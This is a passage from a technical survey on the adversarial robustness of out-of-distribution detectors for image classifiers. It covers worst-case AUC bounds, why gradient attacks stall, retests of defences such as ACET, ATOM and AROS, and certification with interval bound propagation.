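This two-sided requirement is stricter even in principle. If only OOD images can be perturbed, some detector can meet the requirement unless an ID image lies within $\varepsilon$ of an OOD image. If both can be perturbed, no detector can meet it when an ID image lies within $2\varepsilon$ of an OOD image, because the $\varepsilon$-balls around the two images then share a point that the detector would have to both accept and reject.

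Robustness to attacks that lower a detector's score doesn't imply robustness to attacks that raise it, or vice versa. Stoica and colleagues tested PRO, a detector that perturbs each input to lower its score before comparing the score with the threshold. With GEN as the underlying score and a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PRO's AUC was 56.0% under score-lowering attacks but only 10.5% under score-raising ones. They conclude that pushing scores one way gives a detector some protection against attacks that push the same way, but can make it more vulnerable to attacks that push the other way.

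The argument from atypicality fits badly with a definition of OOD by label. If a blurred dog counts as in-distribution, so should a dog whose pixels have changed by 0.01. The argument from accuracy is better. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which has certificates only around OOD inputs, has an accuracy of 90.1%. They compare it with a classifier certified around ID inputs at a slightly smaller radius, which has an accuracy of 71.2%. The comparison is indirect because that classifier's certificate covers its label and not a detector's score, but a loss of 19 points would rule out most uses. Chen and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy from training against both attacks, though at a radius of only 1/255 and without a certificate.

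The right requirement depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person looks at each rejected image, a score-lowering attack mostly wastes that person's time. For a car approaching a stop sign, the same attack could be fatal. Meinke and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs robustness on the ID side can combine their detector with a robust classifier. They tried this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps the correct label for 58.5% of attacked images at 8/255, and adding their detector improved the separation of ID from OOD images in all but one case. However, an attack can push a stop sign's score below the threshold without changing its label, and they did not test for this because they attacked only the OOD images when measuring detection.

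### Attacks on the classifier

Tests in which the attack targets the classifier, like those of Lorenz and colleagues, imply a third requirement, which conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues:

| Perturbed image | Attacker's aim | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (OOD) | The detector accepts it | Reject |
| Dog (ID) | The detector rejects it | Accept |
| Dog (ID) | The classifier labels it a frog | Reject for Lorenz and colleagues, accept for Chen and colleagues |

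The disagreement can reverse a ranking of detectors. On ImageNet, with PGD attacks of radius 4/255, Lorenz and colleagues measured an AUC of 99.95% for the Mahalanobis detector and 4.1% for softmax confidence. They counted unaltered images as ID and altered images as OOD. PGD tends to produce a wrong label with very high confidence, so the altered images score higher than the originals and softmax confidence accepts them. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, accepting them is correct and the Mahalanobis detector fails.

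Chen and colleagues measured the same behaviour at a radius of 1/255. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary ID images, CIFAR-10 detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the images altered to fool the classifier. They take this as evidence that such images are closer to ID than to OOD, but how these detectors behave can't establish whether a detector should reject such images.

Lorenz and colleagues also propose a roadmap for evaluation, partly because the OpenOOD benchmark did not include adversarial examples. It has four levels:

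1. Use strong attacks, and avoid settings that weaken them.
2. Go beyond a small network trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Explain how the detector counters the attack, and check whether an attacker can get round that mechanism. If part of a detector blocks gradients, for example, an attacker can replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing them.
4. Attack with methods designed for the particular detector, or turn OOD images into apparent ID images.

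They ask every new detector to meet at least the first level. This order is unhelpful for the chimpanzee problem because the score-raising attack appears only at level four. A detector could meet the first two levels without anyone having tried to fool the detector itself.

### The worst-case AUC

Suppose that the attacker may change only OOD inputs. For an OOD image $z$, let $M(z)$ be the highest score anywhere in its perturbation ball, counting only valid images. The worst-case AUC replaces each OOD score with this maximum:

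$$\text{worst-case AUC} = \Pr_{x\,\text{ID},\; z\,\text{OOD}}\big[S(x) > M(z)\big], \qquad M(z) = \max_{z' \in B(z)} S(z').$$

The attacker chooses the best perturbation of each OOD image but can't choose which image to start from. Meinke and colleagues considered allowing that too, but a single OOD image with high confidence would then bring the AUC close to zero, however good the detector was on the others.

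Nobody can compute $M(z)$ exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack gives a number $L(z)$ that is at most $M(z)$, because the score at any point in the ball can't exceed the maximum. A certificate gives a number $U(z)$ that is at least $M(z)$. An ID image that outscores $U(z)$ must therefore outscore $M(z)$, and an ID image that outscores $M(z)$ must outscore $L(z)$. Averaging over all pairs gives

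$$\Pr\big[S(x) > U(z)\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[S(x) > M(z)\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[S(x) > L(z)\big],$$

which puts the worst-case AUC between the guaranteed AUC on the left and the adversarial AUC on the right.

A made-up example has four ID inputs with scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two OOD inputs:

| | First OOD input | Second OOD input | ID input wins | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 8 of 8 pairs | 100% |
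| Highest score found by attack | 0.55 | 0.90 | 6 of 8 pairs | 75% |
| Proven upper bound | 0.70 | 0.97 | 4 of 8 pairs | 50% |

The true maximum for the first OOD input lies between 0.55 and 0.70, and whether it reaches 0.60 determines the result for one pair. The true maximum for the second lies between 0.90 and 0.97, and whether it reaches 0.95 determines the result for another. The worst-case AUC is therefore 75% if neither maximum reaches its threshold, 62.5% if one does, and 50% if both do. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound of 75%, and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound of 50%.

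If the attacker may also lower the ID scores, say to 0.97, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.35, the ID input scores higher than the attacked OOD input in only three of the eight pairs. The adversarial AUC then drops from 75% to 37.5%, although the detector and the OOD attack are unchanged.

The gap between the two bounds varies widely. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained certified models on several datasets with the same method. For house numbers against CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC was 97.3% and the adversarial AUC was 97.7%, which leaves almost no doubt about the worst-case AUC. For digits against handwritten letters, the figures were 3.3% and 53.8%, so the worst-case AUC could be anywhere from near zero to slightly above chance. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset but computed the guaranteed bounds on the full test set, so sampling error can slightly affect the comparison. The guaranteed AUC is certain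 not to exceed the adversarial AUC only when both are computed on the same images.

A wide gap between the guaranteed AUC and the adversarial AUC can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and the gap alone doesn't show which. For one CIFAR-10 model tested on uniform noise, Meinke and colleagues found a guaranteed AUC of 35.0% and an adversarial AUC of 94.7%. They suspected that a stronger attack might lower the adversarial AUC.

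Two conventions affect how to interpret these numbers. Meinke and colleagues set the guaranteed AUC to 0 for any detector without a proven bound. A 0 of this kind means that nothing is known about the detector's worst case, and a certified 3.3% is hardly better. The strict inequality in the formula also counts ties as losses, so a detector that gives every image the same score gets 0% instead of 50%. Ties can occur because limited numerical precision can make very similar confidences identical.

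### Why an attack can stall

Zero gradients can hide a vulnerability from an attack, and they are a bigger problem for OOD detection than for classification. An accurate classifier's output is unlikely to be constant across the ball of allowed perturbations around a dog photograph, so an attack usually has some gradient to follow. But adversarial training on outliers rewards a network for giving the same low confidence everywhere around an outlier, which pushes the gradient there towards zero.

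Suppose the log-odds of "dog" are $-2.2 + 10\,\max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values plus a constant. For the chimpanzee photograph $a = -0.2$, so the log-odds are $-2.2$ and the confidence is 0.10. A tiny change in any pixel keeps $a$ below zero, so the confidence does not change. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD, which moves only in the direction of the gradient's sign, never leaves the starting image. A tester would record a highest confidence of 0.10.

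But suppose the absolute weights add up to 50. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises $a$ by 0.5, from $-0.2$ to 0.3. The log-odds become 0.8 and the confidence 0.69. The ball therefore contains a perturbation that fools the detector, but the attack missed it because no slope led towards it.

Starting from a random point may not help much. If all the weights have the same absolute size, most of the random changes cancel, so a random start in the ball typically shifts $a$ by only about 0.005, far less than the 0.2 needed to escape. Real networks have many units and more ways to escape, but a few random restarts may still all land in the same flat region.

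Bitterwolf and colleagues had the reverse problem on MNIST. Random starts there can change a pixel value by up to 0.3, which for their models often moved an image into a flat region where the attack got stuck. Starting close to the original image would have preserved any gradient there.

### Building a stronger test

The attack should optimise the score that the system uses. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested a Mahalanobis detector that first nudges each input to raise its score, but left this step out when computing the attack. After the attack, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 32.5%, compared with 10.3% for softmax confidence. Some of that advantage may be real, but the figure can't show how much, because the attack optimised a slightly different function from the one being tested.

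The search should also start from several kinds of point. Meinke and colleagues use three uniformly random points in the ball, three points extremely close to the original, and a version of the image with its contrast reduced as far as the radius allows. The nearby points avoid the problem with large random starts. Unlike random noise, lowering the contrast moves all the pixel values towards mid-grey together.

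A single gradient step is rarely enough to test a detector. When Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, changed the label in 59% of cases, while PGD, which takes many, changed it in 99.9%. Step size also matters. In one of their attacks, Meinke and colleagues start with a large step, halve it whenever a step fails to raise the confidence, and increase it by 10% after a success. Another of their attacks runs for 500 steps from each of five random restarts.

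Methods that don't use the gradient at the current point can succeed where PGD stalls. A black-box search tries larger changes and keeps those that raise the score. Meinke and colleagues allow it 5,000 queries per image. It can still fail if every trial lands in the same flat region. A transfer attack applies a perturbation that works on another network to the one under test, since both may respond to similar patterns. Without transfer attacks, Bitterwolf and colleagues would have significantly overestimated the robustness of some methods.

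The tester should then keep each image's highest score across all attacks, not just the scores from the attack with the lowest overall AUC. Suppose one attack raises two OOD images to 0.85 and 0.50, and another raises them to 0.30 and 0.90. Against the four ID scores in the earlier example, each attack alone gives an AUC of 75%. Taking the higher score for each image, 0.85 and 0.90, gives an AUC of 50%.

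A certified model can be used to check how strong an attack is. For their main CIFAR-10 model, Meinke and colleagues found that the adversarial AUC exceeded the guaranteed AUC by at most 1.4 percentage points on the four main OOD datasets, so no attack could have lowered the AUC much further. The same attack might still fall well short of the worst case on a model that is harder to search, and there is no way to tell without a certificate.

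### Detectors that use random noise

Some detectors add random noise to the input before scoring it, so the same image gets a slightly different score each time. An attacker who follows the gradient for one draw of the noise may end up with a perturbation that works only for that draw. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$:

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[S(x+\eta)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S(x+\eta_j).$$

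This method, called expectation over transformation, searches for a perturbation that raises the score under typical noise. The tester should then measure the result with fresh draws of noise. An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If an altered chimpanzee image passes 10% of the time and each attempt uses independent noise, an attacker who can submit it twenty times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once.

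Averaging isn't always the stronger attack. The detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each image and combines their median with a measure of how much the scores vary. In their main tests, the attack follows the gradient of the underlying score without noise. They argue that the noise is mild enough for this gradient to point in the right direction, whereas an averaged gradient is a rough estimate. When they attacked the full detector with averaging, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, its AUC was about 3 percentage points higher than under the simpler attack. This supports their choice, but the comparison covers one dataset, one radius and only five noisy copies, so a better averaged attack could still lower their figures.

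They also report that black-box attacks could not reliably fool ROSS within a radius of 8/255. That adds little reassurance, because their white-box attack at the same radius reduced the AUC of the GEN version from 84.7% to 54.3% by finding perturbations that the black-box attacks missed.

### Signs of an unreliable figure

- The description of the test omits the norm, the radius or which inputs the attacker could change.
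- The attack optimises a simplified score, and nobody has tried attacking the full detector.
- The whole test consists of one gradient step, or of one search from one starting point.
- A black-box or transfer attack does more damage than the white-box attack, which means that the white-box search got stuck.
- The AUC levels off well above zero as the radius grows.
- The detector looks almost perfect on some OOD datasets and defenceless on others, as Meinke and colleagues found when they retested the published defences ATOM and ACET.
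- The authors call a figure "worst-case" although it comes only from attacks.

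## Defences tested only by attack

Outlier exposure lowers the confidence at each training outlier, but confidence still rises steeply around it. An obvious fix is to attack each outlier during training and lower the confidence at the point the attack finds. Most published defences build on this idea, and a few change the features or the score instead. The evidence for all of them is an adversarial AUC, which can overstate robustness but never understate it.

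### Training on the worst point in the ball

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf introduced the first of these defences, ACET, in 2019. For each outlier $z$, ACET penalises $M(z)$, the highest confidence anywhere in the perturbation ball, as used in the worst-case AUC. Each training step approximates $M(z)$ by running an attack such as PGD on the current network, starting from $z$, and then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence at the point the attack reached.

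The earlier arithmetic shows why this should help. An outlier with exactly 10% for each of ten classes could still reach a confidence of 0.71 after changes of 0.01 per value. The outlier exposure loss at the original image is 2.30, its minimum, so training on that image cannot reduce it further. At the perturbed image, the loss is 3.13 if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. Training on the perturbed image lowers this loss, which requires the network to change its behaviour around the outlier as well as at it.

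A network trained against PGD attacks on outliers can lower its training loss by flattening the gradient near an outlier, so that PGD stalls before it finds a high-confidence input. Neither the training loss nor a test with the same kind of attack distinguishes this from confidence that is low throughout the ball around the outlier.

ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, extends the idea to ID images. It minimises

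$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log p_y(x')\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\text{outlier}}\Big[\max_{z' \in B(z)} -\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z')\Big],$$

which is the outlier exposure loss with a maximum over the perturbation ball in front of each term. The first maximum looks for a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, not for one that makes it unsure. It still protects against score-lowering attacks, because the confidence is never lower than the probability of the correct class. If "dog" keeps a probability of at least 0.9 everywhere around a dog photograph, the confidence there is at least 0.9 too.

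Chen and colleagues also tried two reduced versions that used perturbed ID images, one with no outliers and one with unperturbed outliers. Both did worse than the full method. ALOE's headline gains in AUC under attacks of radius 1/255 were 58.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100.

### Finding better outliers

Most images scraped from the web look nothing like CIFAR-10 and soon become easy to reject, so later defences focus on choosing which outliers to attack. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example of why the choice matters.

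Suppose that each image has a single feature value, that ID images have values up to 0.9, and that real OOD images start at 1.1. An attacker can move any value by 0.1, which can raise ID images to 1.0 and lower OOD images to 1.0, so the only safe threshold is 1.0. Now suppose that the training outliers start at 1.5. Attacks during training lower them only to 1.4, so any threshold between 1.0 and 1.4 separates the training images perfectly, even under attack. If training settles on 1.3, the detector accepts real OOD images with values from 1.1 to 1.3 without any attack, and those up to 1.4 with one. If the training outliers had started at 1.1, only a threshold of 1.0 would have separated them from ID images under attack.

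Three defences try to get closer outliers in different ways:

- ATOM (2021), by the same five researchers as ALOE, picks informative outliers from a large collection instead of drawing them at random. Its tests perturb only the OOD images.
- ATD (Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't tell from real ones, to make outliers for adversarial training. Its tests perturb both ID and OOD images.
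- RODEO (2024), which also has Mirzaei as first author, synthesises outliers with a diffusion model and CLIP. The aim is to make them diverse but similar to the ID images in style and content.

### The retest of ATOM and ACET

The ATOM paper reported almost perfect adversarial AUCs for both ATOM and ACET at a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues retested the models released with that paper at 0.01, about a third of the radius that the models were trained to withstand. They also retrained both methods with the original code, but with their own network, a radius of 0.01 and outliers from OpenImages, a large photograph collection. The attacks were the gradient and black-box searches described earlier, and they perturbed only the OOD images. These are the AUCs before and after the attack with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

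| OOD images | ATOM, retrained | ATOM, released | ACET, retrained | ACET, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3% → 21.7% | 93.7% → 14.4% | 86.0% → 4.0% | 91.2% → 80.5% |
| SVHN | 94.4% → 24.1% | 99.6% → 8.6% | 99.3% → 4.6% | 95.3% → 87.6% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 79.8% → 20.1% | 99.7% → 40.0% | 89.2% → 3.7% | 98.9% → 95.0% |
| Smooth noise | 99.5% → 73.2% | 99.6% → 18.8% | 99.9% → 40.2% | 99.9% → 98.3% |

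Three of the four models fail badly. On the three sets of photographs, retrained ACET is hardly better than ordinary outlier exposure. Under the same attack, outlier exposure's AUC against CIFAR-100 falls below 1%. ATOM does somewhat better, but its AUC under attack exceeds 50% only once, when the retrained model reaches 73.2% on smooth noise.

The fourth model, the released CIFAR-10 version of ACET, is an exception. It keeps an adversarial AUC of 80.5% against CIFAR-100, higher than any other model in that comparison, including the certified ones. Meinke and colleagues write in their main text that the released models do even worse than the retrained ones. That is true of ATOM on three of the four OOD datasets, but the results in their appendix contradict it for this ACET model.

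The released ACET model may be more robust because it was trained at a larger radius, with a different architecture and different outliers. It also has the lowest accuracy of the four, at 91.5%, as one would expect if it had traded some accuracy for real robustness. But the attack may instead have stalled, and ACET has no certificate that would rule this out. The CIFAR-100 model released alongside it gives some reason to suspect this, since its AUC against CIFAR-10 falls from 79.8% to 0.2% under attack. Formal verification can prove some bounds for ACET models after training, but they are weaker than those for models trained with a bound in the loss.

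ATOM's CIFAR-100 results are erratic in the other direction. The released model falls to 0.2% against CIFAR-10, while the retrained one keeps 50.3%. But the retrained model's accuracy is only 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. Meinke and colleagues found that both methods give inconsistent results from one training run to another, sometimes with almost no robustness, and they think a better attack could well lower the remaining figures.

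Even detectors with good adversarial AUCs perform poorly at a fixed threshold. The retrained CIFAR-100 version of ATOM has an adversarial AUC of 67.0% against SVHN, well above chance, but with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 97.4% of the attacked SVHN images.

Unfamiliar test images are only part of the explanation. On held-out images from OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, the retrained CIFAR-10 models have AUCs of 73.4% for ATOM and 81.7% for ACET before any attack, compared with 99.7% for outlier exposure. Attacks reduce ATOM's AUC to 22.3% and ACET's to 5.6%. On uniform noise, both models stay at or near 100% under attack. In these two training runs, the models seem never to have properly learned to reject the outliers they were given, although they became very good at rejecting noise.

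One of the best results in the same work comes from a classifier with no special training for OOD detection. Meinke and colleagues took a publicly available CIFAR-10 classifier, adversarially trained on ID images, and used its confidence as the score. Attacks with a radius of 0.01 reduce its AUC only from 82.7% to 75.3% against CIFAR-100 and from 90.0% to 84.0% against SVHN. Its accuracy is 87.4%, about eight points lower than with ordinary training. The AUC results seem to conflict with Sehwag and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained classifiers are more vulnerable around OOD images than around ID ones. However, Sehwag and colleagues used a larger attack radius and a different network, and a classifier can be more vulnerable around OOD images than ID ones while still being much harder to fool there than an ordinary classifier.

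### A larger radius and attacks on both sides

Mirzaei and Mathis retested ATOM, ALOE, ATD and RODEO at 8/255, with perturbations of both ID and OOD images. The PGD attack used 1,000 steps from each of ten random starts. They added AutoAttack, a standard collection of gradient and black-box attacks, and an adaptive variant of it. The table gives AUCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, along with those of their own method, AROS:

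| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |

The four older defences all score below chance. For ALOE this does not refute the original claim, because Chen and colleagues tested at one eighth of the radius. The published figures for ATD and RODEO at this radius were higher, but they came from a mixture of OOD datasets that included MNIST, whose digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Against scene photographs from LSUN, which are also far OOD, ATD keeps an AUC of 68.1%, AROS 82.4% and RODEO 85.1%. Generated outliers seem to protect against attacks on far OOD images, but they protect much less well against attacks on near ones.

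Some of these baseline figures need checking. The results for ALOE and ATD against LSUN and iSUN, another scene collection, are identical to the last decimal place whether the ID data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Different classifiers are very unlikely to produce the same eight numbers, so at least one set looks like a copying error.

### AROS and the stability argument

AROS needs no outlier images. Its construction has three stages:

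1. Train a classifier on perturbed ID images, using ten PGD steps, and remove its last layer. What remains turns each image into a feature vector $\phi(x)$.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and draw random vectors from it. Keep only the very unlikely ones and use them as artificial outliers.
3. Train two further layers to separate the ID features from the artificial outliers.

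The first of those further layers is a neural ordinary differential equation. It treats the feature vector as the starting position of a moving point, whose velocity depends on where it is:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z), \qquad z(0) = \phi(x).$$

The network learns $h$, and the position at time 5 goes to the last layer. That layer has orthogonal weights, which should keep the end points of ID and OOD inputs far apart, and it outputs the probability that the input is OOD. The score is the negative of that probability in the convention used here.

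The robustness argument comes from control theory. A point $z^*$ where $h(z^*) = 0$ is an equilibrium, so a state that starts there stays there. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if states that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it over time. If $\phi(x)$ is at such an equilibrium and an attack moves it a little, the equation should carry it back before the last layer computes the score.

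To check stability, one looks at the matrix $A$ of derivatives of $h$ at the equilibrium. Nearby points return if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part. A sufficient condition is that every diagonal entry $a_{ii}$ is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Mirzaei and Mathis turn this into a training loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \gamma_1 \|h(\phi)\|_2 + \gamma_2 \exp\Big(-\sum_i a_{ii}\Big) + \gamma_3 \exp\Big(\sum_i \big(-|a_{ii}| + \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}|\big)\Big).$$

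The first term is the ordinary loss for telling ID features from artificial outliers. The second pushes each training feature towards an equilibrium, and the other two are meant to enforce the condition on $A$. As printed, the third term gets smaller when the diagonal entries become more positive, which would make the equilibrium unstable. The stated aim is the opposite, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.

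The theorems don't bound the score for a given image and radius. Stability guarantees that some neighbourhood of the equilibrium is safe, but doesn't specify its size. An attacker changes pixels, and the argument doesn't limit how far a change of 8/255 can move the features, so the attack may move them outside the safe neighbourhood. The loss encourages the conditions without enforcing them, and does so only at training features. It sums the last condition over all rows, so one row can violate it if the others offset the violation.

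Even inside the safe neighbourhood, protection depends on how quickly the system returns to equilibrium. If a deviation shrinks in proportion to $e^{-at}$, less than 1% of it remains at time 5 when $a = 1$, but 95% remains when $a = 0.01$. Both equilibria are stable, but only the first would undo an attack in time. The stability theory therefore motivates how AROS is trained but does not certify the trained detector.

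The evidence for AROS comes from its tests, which are more thorough than those of its predecessors. Replacing the stability loss with an ordinary classification loss reduces the AUC under PGD from 80.1% to 17.6%, so the stability terms clearly matter. Replacing the artificial outliers with random noise lowers it only to 76.5%. AROS still reaches 56.7% if the underlying classifier has had no adversarial training, which is more surprising because the stability terms train only the layers after it.

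That result could mean that the extra layers absorb perturbations, or only that they make the attack harder to carry out. A layer that pulls nearby features together also shrinks the gradient that reaches the pixels, which can make an attack stall.

Several of the checks are reassuring. AutoAttack, which does not rely on gradients alone, lowers the AUC only slightly further than PGD does. Perturbations transferred from other models do less damage than direct attacks, as one would expect if the direct search were working. At 16/255, three transfer methods leave AUCs between 82.3% and 84.7%, while PGD leaves 70.3%. Continuing to increase the radius would be a useful further test, since an AUC that levelled off well above zero would show that the search had stalled.

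If the figures hold up, AROS is a large improvement, including at a fixed threshold. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rises only from 39.3% to 45.2% under PGD, whereas RODEO's reaches 81.3%. AROS also resists strong non-adversarial noise. Its AUC falls only from 88.2% to 84.3% under Gaussian noise from a standard corruption benchmark, while ATOM's falls from 94.2% to 57.3%. This noise is much heavier than the random changes of 0.01 considered earlier.

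The defence loses some detection accuracy on clean images. Using a large pretrained transformer as the underlying network raises the AUC without an attack to 94.3%, but the AUC under attack then falls to 71.6%. Training on one graphics card takes about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for the full ImageNet.

Mirzaei and Mathis also compared AROS with purification, which uses a generative model to clean each input before it reaches the detector. For the purification method AdvRAD, they measured an AUC of 61.0% before the attack and 49.0% after it. They argue that a diffusion model trained only on ID images tends to make every input look more like those images. It may remove the attacker's changes from a chimpanzee photograph, but it can also make the chimpanzee look more like a dog.

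### Training against a different attack

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) also avoids outlier images and changes the attack used in training. Its method, SaGD, perturbs ID images with an attack called Jitter. Before applying softmax, Jitter divides all logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by 10, so logits of 0.02 and 0.01 become 10 and 5. A network therefore can't weaken the attack merely by producing logits in a narrow range. Jitter then pushes the resulting probabilities as far as possible from the correct label, with some random noise added, and reduces the size of the perturbation once the predicted label changes.

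The network trains on the perturbed images and has two feature spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where the loss pulls images towards a central point for their class and pushes the central points apart. The other is a hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies such as breeds within species. The optimiser favours weights around which the loss is fairly flat, because adversarial training tends to create sharp minima that are hard to converge to. This flatness concerns small changes to the weights, so it doesn't by itself limit how much small changes to the pixels can change the score.

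Li and colleagues report that SaGD improves on ATD by 7.5 percentage points of AUC and 14.9 points of FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and by 10.2 and 17.7 points with CIFAR-100. These are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. Testing several attacks helps show whether training on Jitter carries over to others, but the average is the wrong summary for security because an attacker would choose the most effective attack. For example, a detector with an AUC of 10% under one attack and 90% in the other five conditions would still average 77%.

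### Scoring noisy copies

Adding random noise to the input is a defence that needs no retraining. The detector scores several noisy copies of each input and uses the median, which helps if an attack has found only a narrow peak in the score. Suppose that 10 of 25 noisy copies of an attacked chimpanzee photograph stay on the peak and score 0.95, while the other 15 score 0.30. The average is 0.56, but the median is 0.30. The large spread also suggests that the high score depends on the exact pixel values.

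Taking the median score over noisy copies of an input doesn't stop an attacker who finds a broad region of high scores instead of a narrow peak, because most of the copies then score highly too. Noise makes such a region harder to find, but only a proven bound on the median can rule out the attack.

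## Certifying low confidence with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a proven upper bound on a detector's score without searching for attacks. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take inside the perturbation ball, then uses these to compute a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. Each unit's value stays within its range for any perturbation in the ball. The ranges may be wider than necessary, so the bound may be higher than the maximum score an attacker can reach, but it can't be lower.

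### Passing limits through a layer

A single unit computes $a = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where each input $x_i$ lies between a lower and an upper limit. Since $a$ rises with $x_i$ when $w_i$ is positive and falls when $w_i$ is negative, $a$ is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. It is smallest when each input is at the opposite limit.

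For a whole layer, let $W_+$ contain the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros everywhere else. Writing $\overline{x}$ for upper limits and $\underline{x}$ for lower limits, Meinke and colleagues state the rule for layer $l$ as

$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+ \overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_- \underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big), \qquad \underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+ \underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_- \overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big).$$

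Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper bounds before the activation gives the bounds after it. For an image $x$ and an $l_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$, the calculation starts from $x - \varepsilon$ and $x + \varepsilon$, clipped to $[0, 1]$.

Calculating the bound takes only a few times as much computation as running the network normally. The bound is valid for any network of this kind and any input, including images unlike anything in the training data. Training affects only whether the bound is low enough to be useful.

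### From logits to confidence

Confidence depends on the differences between logits, so Bitterwolf and colleagues bound those differences and not the logits themselves. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_k(z)}$ gives

$$p_k(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-(f_k(z) - f_l(z))}} .$$

This probability rises whenever one of the differences $f_k - f_l$ rises. If $D_{kl}$ is a proven upper limit on $f_k - f_l$ over the whole ball $B$, then

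$$\max_{z \in B} \mathrm{Conf}(z) \;\le\; \max_k \; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-D_{kl}}} .$$

$D_{kl}$ is calculated by subtracting the last-layer weights for class $l$ from those for class $k$ and applying the IBP rule to the result. With ten classes, there are 90 of these bounds. If they are all 0, the confidence is at most 10%. If they are all 1, it is at most 23%, and if they are all 3, it is at most 69%.

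Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, note that this formula matches one of their basic softmax bounds. They also derive tighter bounds that vary with the logits, which help a method that tracks how the logits move together. For a method that uses only the upper limits $D_{kl}$ for class $k$, the simple formula is the best available, because the limits alone don't rule out all of them occurring at once.

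### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \quad f_1 = 2h_1 + h_2, \quad f_2 = 2h_2 .$$

The logit difference is $f_1 - f_2 = 2h_1 - h_2$. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ it equals $-0.5$, so the network predicts class 2 with a confidence of 0.622. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, IBP gives these limits:

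| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $f_1 - f_2$ | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The last row gives $D_{12} = 0.1$ and $D_{21} = 0.7$, so the probability of class 1 is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.1}) = 0.525$ and that of class 2 is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.7}) = 0.668$. The confidence bound is the larger of the two, 0.668, which an attacker can reach exactly by moving the input to $(0.6, 0.6)$. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector would provably reject every input in the ball.

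Bounding the two logits separately would have given a looser bound. Since $f_1$ ranges from 0.3 to 1.1 and $f_2$ from 0.6 to 1.4, the upper bound on $f_2 - f_1$ would be 1.1, which gives a confidence bound of 0.750. Subtracting the weights first gives a tighter bound because it cancels part of the contribution of $h_2$, which appears in both logits.

The bound for class 1 is still too high. To get $f_1 - f_2 = 0.1$, the attacker would need $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.3$ at the same time. But $h_1$ reaches 0.2 only at $(0.6, 0.4)$, where $h_2$ is 0.5, and $h_2$ falls to 0.3 only at $(0.4, 0.4)$, where $h_1$ is 0. The largest value of $f_1 - f_2$ for any actual input is $-0.1$, so the probability of class 1 never exceeds 0.475. IBP gives a looser bound because it computes each unit's range separately, without accounting for both units' dependence on the same inputs.

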